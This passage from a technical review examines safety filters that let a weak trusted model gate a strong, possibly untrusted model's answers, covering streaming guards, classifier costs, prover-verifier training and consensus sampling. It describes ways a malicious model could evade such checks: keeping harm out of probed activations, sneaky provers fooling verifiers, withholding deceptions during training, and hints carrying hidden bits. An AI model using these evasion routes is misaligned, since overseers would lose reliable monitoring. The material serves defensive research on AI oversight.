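The unit also determines how often the two models exchange information. The figures in the table are for a 600-token answer written at 30 tokens per second, with the models on separate machines and a 20-millisecond round trip between them.

| Unit | Writing time before any text can appear | Writing lost per rejection | Checks if everything passes | Network delay |
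|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.03 s | Almost none | 600 | 12 s |
| Block of 60 tokens | 2 s | 2 s | 10 | 0.2 s |
| Whole answer | 20 s | 20 s | 1 | 0.02 s |

Gates also differ in how much data they need from the strong model. A verdict gate needs only the text. A likelihood gate that accepts or rejects also needs the strong model's probability for each chosen token. A method that blends the two models' distributions, or draws replacements from their difference, needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1, that is about 128,000 numbers per generated token, or roughly 150 megabytes for a 600-token answer at two bytes per number. Token-by-token methods therefore work best with both models on the same machine. In that setup, Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as the strong model alone.

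### Checking text as it streams

Chatbots usually show text while the model is still writing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes this as a series of irreversible decisions to release text. If the system checks the answer only at the end, the user may already have read any harmful part.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, propose a compromise. The system holds back each sentence until a 4-billion-parameter guard has checked it, and the strong model writes the next sentence in the meantime. The researchers estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with each check taking 36 milliseconds:

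| When the guard checks | Added delay | Earliest text |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 36 ms | After the whole answer |
| After each piece, while the strong model waits | 576 ms | After the first piece |
| After each piece, while the strong model writes on | 36 ms | After the first piece |

In the last arrangement, only the final check adds delay, as long as checking a piece takes less time than writing the next. At 160 tokens per second, a ten-token piece takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, which easily gives the guard enough time to check the previous one. At 320 tokens per second, checking takes slightly longer than writing, and the total added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

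A small enough guard can even check every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed guards that estimate from unfinished text how likely it is to turn harmful. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 99.2 milliseconds to write each token, and guards with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds to check one, so every guard could finish its check before the next token appeared. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, which took 9.8 milliseconds per token, the largest guard finished just in time.

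The hidden checks still use computing power. Over a 600-token answer, the 8-billion-parameter guard would run for 5.7 seconds in total, far longer than it would need to process the finished answer in one parallel pass.

#### False alarms and early stops

Frequent checks also give a good answer more chances to be wrongly stopped. If each check wrongly flags 0.5% of good text and the errors are independent, 16 checks would stop 7.7% of good answers. Yu and colleagues' guard had a similar overall rate, flagging 7.41% of safe answers at some point, averaged over five safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain many sensitive requests, so the rate on everyday conversations would probably be lower.

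In return, the system can stop a bad answer early. On the five benchmarks, the guard flagged unsafe answers after reading 5% to 27% of their tokens on average. If the gate in the 68-second example stopped rejected answers after a quarter of their length, the expected wait would fall to about 32 seconds. A likelihood gate on whole answers can't stop early, because later tokens may raise q/p again.

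A filter that stops answers early can still let harmful information through. Sharma and colleagues cut off answers to 10,000 attack prompts at the token where their filter would have stopped them, and found that 117 already contained harmful information. In a separate test with human attackers, a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

### What carries over from speculative decoding

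Most published speed-ups from speculative decoding don't apply to a filter, because with a filter the large model generates the text. *ProVe* was faster than ordinary decoding only because its large model predicted whole blocks of tokens at once.

Longer blocks can also add computation, because more of the strong model's tokens are thrown away. A rejected token in speculative decoding wastes only a little of the small model's time, but in a filter it wastes the strong model's time. Suppose the strong model writes five tokens at a time, each token passes with probability 0.8, and the weak model replaces the first one that fails. Each round then adds 3.4 tokens to the text on average, so the strong model writes about one and a half tokens for every token of finished text.

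#### When a higher acceptance rate is worth its cost

One rule from speculative decoding does carry over to the gate. A design that gets more tokens accepted is faster only if tokens per round rise by a larger proportion than time per round. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* compared six designs for the small model, all trained on the same data. On the less predictable half of the tasks, the Eagle-3 design produced 3.67 tokens per round and was 2.05 times as fast as ordinary decoding, while the DFlash design produced 3.19 tokens per round but was 2.24 times as fast. Eagle-3's rounds yielded 15% more tokens than DFlash's but took about 26% longer.

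When the gate checks whole answers, a slower check saves time if it raises Z by a larger proportion than it raises G + C. In the 68-second example, replacing the 0.5-second check with a 2-second one lengthens each try by only 7%, so it saves time once Z exceeds 0.322. A larger weak model can therefore easily save time, but only if it accepts more answers. The saving is useful only if the additional answers are good.

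The same study gives reason to be cautious about published speed-ups. In the original papers, the fastest and slowest of four designs differed on school maths problems by 4.60 times the speed of ordinary decoding. The difference shrank to 1.53 times that speed when the researchers retrained the designs on the same data and tested them on the same system.

#### Busy servers

The effect of a busy server also applies to the gate. With an 8-billion-parameter target model and 64 requests at once, most of the designs were still 1.43 to 1.50 times as fast as ordinary decoding when the large model checked up to eight tokens per round. With up to 16 tokens per round, they were only 0.98 to 1.10 times as fast. A chip handling one request has spare capacity to check tokens that may fail, but with many requests this checking competes with useful work. A filter that draws eight answers in parallel would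 have the same problem, and it would waste the strong model's work rather than a small model's.

#### Writing and checking at the same time

Kumar and colleagues run the two models on separate hardware. While the large model checks one block, the small model predicts how the check will turn out and prepares a continuation for each likely result. If one of the predictions is right, the next block is ready immediately. The method was 30% faster on average than the best ordinary speculative decoding, and 20% faster with larger batches. But in the main tests it used five GPUs instead of four, so the average gain per GPU was about 4%.

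A filter can gain much less from this. In speculative decoding, overlapping the two steps hides the small model's writing time, which can be a large part of each round. In the whole-answer example, overlap could hide only the 0.5-second check after 20 seconds of writing, so the gain is at most 2.5%. Preparing continuations for many possible verdicts would also take a lot of computing, because the strong model would have to write them all. Overlap is more useful when the gate checks short pieces, because without it the strong model would have to stop and wait after each one.

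### Filters in practice

Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two filters based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, one to read the prompt and one to read the answer. Together the filters added 23.7% to the estimated cost of running Sonnet. Nearly all of the added cost came from reading prompts, because answers made up only about 3% of the tokens that the filters read.

A gate that reads only answers could therefore add less than 1%, but it would miss harm that depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals by harmless names such as "food flavorings". A likelihood gate also has to read the prompt, because an answer's probability depends on it.

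In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. An earlier prototype, tuned for security above all, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the extra computing and the refusals. The table gives each system's extra computing as a percentage of what the previous generation of filters added, not of the computing used to run the guarded model.

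| System | Extra computing | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Haiku reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A smaller model screens everything and Haiku reads what it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe screens everything and Haiku reads what it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe is a linear classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations as it writes. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to Haiku. In tests with human attackers, the system with the probe had the fewest serious weaknesses per attempt.

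If the previous generation added 23.7% to the guarded model's computing, the system with the probe would add about 0.8%. It refused one request in 2,000 (including any it was right to refuse), so if the system tried again after each refusal, it would need 1.0005 tries on average. These filters screen for a narrow range of dangerous topics, which most conversations never touch. A gate that judges whether a proof is right, or whether a program contains a hidden flaw, would reject far more, so rewriting would take more computing.

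The probe is also a poor fit for an untrusted strong model because it relies on that model's activations. A malicious model might have learned during training to keep signs of harm out of them. *PGuard* (2026) has the same limitation, since it scores each token within the strong model's forward pass and sends only flagged text to an external guard. The system with two separate small models, which would add about 6.6% by the same calculation, is a better guide to the overhead of an independent gate.

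## Can training make the weak model accept more good answers?

Yes, and the most promising approach is to train the weak model as a judge. On hard maths problems, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge helped an 8-billion-parameter writer almost as much as a trained 8-billion-parameter judge did. Training can also bring the two models' probabilities closer together, which raises acceptance under a likelihood gate. But the weak model gives less protection if it is trained to imitate the strong one, and training the strong model to imitate the weak one may make it less capable.

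### Moving the weak model toward the strong one

In speculative decoding, developers train a small model to match a large one so that the large model accepts more of the tokens the small model drafts. On any fixed prefix, the overlap between the two models' next-token distributions is symmetric, so the same training would also make the small model accept more of the large model's tokens.

Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, compared training objectives for a small drafter paired with Qwen3-8B. The usual objectives are KL divergence and cross-entropy. Total variation distance is more direct, because it determines the acceptance rate per token. The table gives the average number of tokens per round, including the one that the large model adds:

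| Training objective | Released drafter, trained further | Drafter trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.57 | |
| Cross-entropy | 4.08 | |
| KL divergence | 4.14 | 4.33 |
| Total variation | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| TVP | 4.48 | 4.65 |

Total variation has a weakness early in training. If the drafter gives almost no probability to a token that the large model favours, a small adjustment hardly changes the distance, so training does little to correct the mistake. TVP therefore uses a family of objectives:

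D = (1/b) × Σ p(x) × [1 − min(1, q(x)/p(x))ᵇ]

When b is close to 0, D behaves much like KL divergence and heavily penalizes the weak model for giving a token too little probability. When b is 1, D equals the total variation distance. Sharma raises b gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

With seven drafted tokens per round, and assuming every token has the same chance of acceptance, the gain from 3.57 to 4.48 tokens corresponds to a rise in per-token acceptance from about 0.75 to 0.82. Part of the gain may come from training on text with long reasoning, which the released drafter may not have seen. The higher rate would help a token-by-token gate but do little for a gate that requires every token of an answer to pass, since at 0.82 a 100-token answer passes about once in 400 million attempts.

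The improvement is also uneven. In a test with Qwen3-14B, the TVP drafter had an overlap of 0.88 where the large model was almost certain of the next token, but only 0.47 where the large model's entropy was between 1 and 2 nats. A strong model's judgement is most likely to matter in these less certain cases.

*REAL Loss* (Tian, 2026) trained a drafter to maximise the expected number of accepted tokens directly. Some earlier objectives multiply average acceptance rates, which ignores that each accepted token determines what comes next. In one of Tian's examples, accepted text continues with token A twice as often as with token B, but such an objective gives B more weight, so training pushes the drafter in the wrong direction. Tian's objective averaged 4.79 tokens per round, compared with 4.66 to 4.75 for rival objectives. Better objectives alone now seem to bring only small gains.

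#### What the weak model could inherit

These drafters would be poor filters for an untrusted model. Many of them take the large model's internal activations as input, so they aren't independent of it. A separate small model would avoid that problem, but if it were trained on the strong model's text, it could learn what it was supposed to screen out.

In the memorised novel example, the weak model reproduces a 50-token passage with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so a likelihood gate with ten tries outputs it with probability at most 10⁻⁴⁹. Suppose the strong model's training text includes the passage often enough that the weak model comes to give each token a probability of 90%. It then reproduces the passage about 0.5% of the time, and the same gate outputs it up to 5% of the time.

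Whether such training is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the weak model's chance of causing harm to its chance of success, which sets the lowest harm limit that a gate can guarantee. Suppose the strong model succeeds 90% of the time and causes harm 1% of the time, while the weak model succeeds 1% of the time and causes harm once in ten million attempts. If training turns the weak model into a mixture of 90% the original and 10% the strong model, its success rate rises about tenfold, to 9.9%, but its chance of causing harm rises about ten-thousandfold. For a system that succeeds 90% of the time, the lowest harm limit then rises from about one in 110,000 to about one in 110.

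Developers could train the weak model only on strong answers that passed a check. This helps against harms the check can detect, but a hidden message or a well-disguised security hole would stay in the training data. Training the weak model further on text that people already trust is safer but may raise the overlap less.

### Moving the strong model toward the weak one

Under a likelihood gate, retraining the strong model could reduce ability but does not weaken the guarantee, because the limit of R × q(y) depends only on the weak model and the number of tries.

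*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses one model's probabilities to train another. The generator writes several responses to a prompt, a separate verifier computes the log-probability of their tokens, and training favours the responses to which the verifier gives higher log-probability. The two models can have different tokenizers, because the method matches their tokens by the characters they cover. It needs no reference answers or human ratings.

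The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight verifiers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its responses to 805 prompts against those of the original model and of Qwen's instruction-tuned version. A tie counted as half a win.

| Verifier | Win rate against the original | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
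| Gemma with about 4 billion parameters | 70.0% | 34.0% |

All the real verifiers had win rates of about 59% or more against the original. Larger ones generally did better, and the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, had the lowest win rate among them.

This is only somewhat encouraging, because the generator was tiny and most of the verifiers were at least as large, so a stronger model was usually guiding a weaker one. Even the 270-million-parameter verifier had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the generator. The experiment also measured response quality, not how many responses would pass a gate.

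With a capable generator, the same reward could pull ability down. Suppose training maximises the average of ln q(y) minus a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the original strong model. The best distribution is then proportional to p(y) × q(y). In the earlier example, where the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak model 10%, this gives:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
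| Strong model right on its own | 80% | 31% |
| Acceptance rate per answer | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Gated system right within three tries | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Gated system wrong within three tries | 43.8% | 86.6% |

Acceptance more than doubles, but almost all the extra accepted answers are wrong, so a higher acceptance rate is a poor goal on its own.

The training is much more useful when the models differ in wording. Suppose both models always give the right answer in one of two phrasings, but the strong model uses the first 90% of the time and the weak model uses the second 90% of the time. Their overlap is 0.2. If the strong model learns to match the weak model's phrasing, the overlap rises to 1 without reducing accuracy. The reward would have to count correctness as well as likelihood to get this benefit without the loss above, and that requires problems with known answers.

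Training the strong model on the weak model's probabilities also weakens the argument for a larger allowance. That argument assumed that a malicious model could not predict what the safe models would write, and this training teaches it to do so.

### Teaching the strong model to write checkable answers

With a verdict gate, the strong model has to give answers whose correctness the weak model can recognise, but it doesn't have to write like the weak model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to give such answers, using school maths problems with known solutions.

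Their game has a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that convince it. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
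2. They train the prover against the new verifier. A solution that fits its role earns more the further its score is above the average for that problem. Any solution below the average gets a fixed penalty.

In the ideal result, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. For a verdict gate, this means a true accept rate of 1 and a false accept rate of 0 even when the writer is trying to deceive.

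Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People given 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. A prover trained only to be correct became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of about 20 points would remain even if a gate accepted every correct solution, because it occurs before any filtering.

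#### How weak the verifier can be

The results depended heavily on the verifier's size, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by the computing power used in initial training. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack they tried after the first round. With a thousandth, some attacks still worked several rounds later. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow.

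Training also worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, the sibling models that accept the most tokens under a likelihood gate may be the easiest for a malicious strong model to fool under a verdict gate.

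The sneaky role helps safety by giving the verifier deliberate deceptions to train against. This protection depends on how good those deceptions are, so a strong model that withheld its best ones during training would leave the verifier unprepared for them.

#### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to prove it. Kim and Lee tested a way to separate the two tasks. They trained one model to solve problems, froze it, and then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version tried to defend wrong answers.

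The solver and translator were based on Llama 2 7B and the verifier on Qwen2 1.5B. On 1,024 school maths problems, accuracy was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They noticed little improvement in the text when the verifier had only half a billion parameters.

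The method works for maths because a solution has a final answer that the translator can preserve. A program has no equivalent, so rewriting its code to be easier to read might also change what the program does.

#### Accurate models are not always easy to follow

Without special training, more accurate models don't seem to be easier for weak models to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on maths, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each piece and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer.

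Models that were more accurate tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came eleventh out of 12 for how much its reasoning helped. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and helped the most. In maths and logic, reasoning that helped small models finish a problem also tended to be easier for weak models to verify, but this link was weaker when the answer depended on facts. The choice of strong model can therefore affect how well a weak judge works.

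#### Asking questions instead of training

Two models can also play a version of the game without training. In *Trust but Verify*, the strong model breaks its argument into three to five claims, and the weak model accepts, rejects or challenges the most doubtful one. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the weak model accepts it and the strong model never changed it.

On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in this way, and 84.2% of those were right. About 54% of the remaining answers were right too. These figures imply that Haiku accepted roughly 84% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini was much stricter with GPT-5.4. It accepted 43% of answers, and 97.6% of those were right, but it accepted only about 54% of all the right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the weak model in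 some weaker pairs accepted right answers no more often than wrong ones, or even less often.

### Training the judge

Developers can teach the weak model to find mistakes instead of changing how the strong model writes. This is difficult because a label of "wrong" doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used the fact that a model shown a correct solution can often find a mistake it would miss unaided.

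The judge reads an attempt and writes a verdict with an explanation. The same model, when shown the correct solution, acts as the teacher by assigning probabilities to what could come next in the explanation. Training moves the judge's probabilities toward the teacher's and also rewards correct verdicts. After training, the judge works without the solution.

The researchers tested this on competition maths problems that the writer, Qwen3-8B, solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. The writer could revise each rejected answer using the judge's feedback, for up to 20 rounds. The figures are the share of problems right at the end:

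| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 20.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | No better than the 8B | 26.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | No better than the 8B | 21.7% |

Training brought the 4B judge within a point of the trained 8B judge, and the 1.7B judge to about the level of the untrained 8B judge. Simpler methods helped much less. Rewarding the 8B judge only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and training it to copy the teacher's explanations didn't help.

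The judge also gave the writer feedback, so these figures don't measure the effect of filtering alone. To separate the two effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with perfect ones. Feedback from an untrained judge then raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with an uninformative message, and feedback from the trained judge added another 3.2 points. A gate that returned only a verdict would lose this benefit.

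Other tests more closely resemble filtering. When the trained 8B judge and the untrained judge accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained judge accepted were correct three to five times as often. Selecting an accepted answer from several independent attempts also worked better with the trained judge. The researchers don't report how many correct answers it rejected, so the results show better selection but not necessarily a higher true accept rate. With a more accurate judge, developers could still use a more lenient threshold and accept more good answers without accepting more bad ones.

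This training poses less risk to trust than imitation does, because the judge learns to criticise the strong model's attempts and the correct solutions come from a dataset. Its main limitation is that the judge learns from honest mistakes. To prepare a judge for sabotage, developers would need examples of sabotage with the flaw marked, perhaps from a sneaky prover. They might also have to withhold the feedback from the strong model, because explaining why an attack failed would help a malicious model improve the next one.

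### Changing the task

If the two models rarely agree on long texts, people could ask for something they can agree on more easily. Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to do this in an appendix to their work on consensus sampling, but have not tested them.

#### Short and constrained answers

The two models' distributions overlap more on short answers because there are fewer choices where they can differ. Suppose each answer is a sequence of yes-or-no choices, and one model picks "yes" 50% of the time while the other picks it 52% of the time. The overlap over whole sequences is about 0.87 for 64 choices and about 0.11 for 6,400.

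A fixed format also merges different wordings of the same answer. If two models recommend the same chemical in different sentences, their texts may have almost no overlap, but their overlap on the chemical's formula is 1. Merging outputs this way never reduces the overlap.

However, a narrow format can't supply missing knowledge. The question that the strong model gets right 80% of the time and the weak model 10% of the time already has only two possible answers, and the overlap is still 0.3. A narrow format removes disagreement about style, so the remaining disagreement is about which answer is correct. The format also excludes explanations and other useful detail.

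The weak model may accept long texts more often than multiplying acceptance rates across the text would suggest. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue the punctuation style already in the text, so two models with different habits would disagree when the style first appears, but not at every later comma.

#### Hints for a small model

In another proposal, several strong models each write a short hint, and a small trusted model writes an answer from each one. Every answer would then be mostly in the small model's style, which should increase the overlap between them. This approach could also preserve more capability than a narrow format, because a hint could supply the one step that the small model would almost never find.

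But a strong model can also use a hint to influence the answer. A ten-token hint from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can carry up to 170 bits, far more than the 6.7 bits that a likelihood gate allows with 100 tries. If the gate compares answers based on hints from several strong models, a malicious hint succeeds only if the resulting answer is also likely given the other hints. Computing these probabilities exactly would be difficult because it requires summing over every hint each strong model might have written.

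The strong models could also check the small model's finished answers and reject invalid ones. This again limits the system to answers that the small model sometimes writes.

#### A common target

The most ambitious idea is to train strong models toward a shared *canonical distribution*. One candidate is the small model's distribution restricted to good answers, such as valid proofs. Valid proofs would keep their probabilities relative to one another, and everything else would have probability zero.

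This target would keep the strong models' ability while staying as close to the small model as perfect accuracy allows. If the small model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, the target makes each valid proof a million times as likely, a divergence of 13.8 nats over the whole answer. Differences in style add nothing to this divergence. Sampling from the small model until it wrote a valid proof would take a million attempts on average, so the strong models would have to learn to produce such proofs directly. Two models that both matched the target would overlap almost completely.

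A harmful answer that counts as valid would also become a million times as likely, so the target's safety depends on how well the test for good answers excludes harmful ones.

#### Is low overlap a temporary problem?

Kalai and colleagues describe dealing with low overlap as the next stage of their research programme. In their image test, the share of prompts with no accepted image fell from 37% with one try to zero with four. But the test used only 30 prompts, and the two safe sources were the same image model, so they already overlapped perfectly.

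Results with separate models are less encouraging. Consensus sampling abstained most of the time in the simulations used to test Reliable Consensus Sampling, and Vyas and colleagues found little overlap on long texts even between language models trained in the same way. CP-Fuse, which Kalai and colleagues cite as a precedent for turning a strict theory into a practical method, lost most of the strong model's lead when the other model was much weaker. It therefore offers limited support for filtering a strong model with a weak one.
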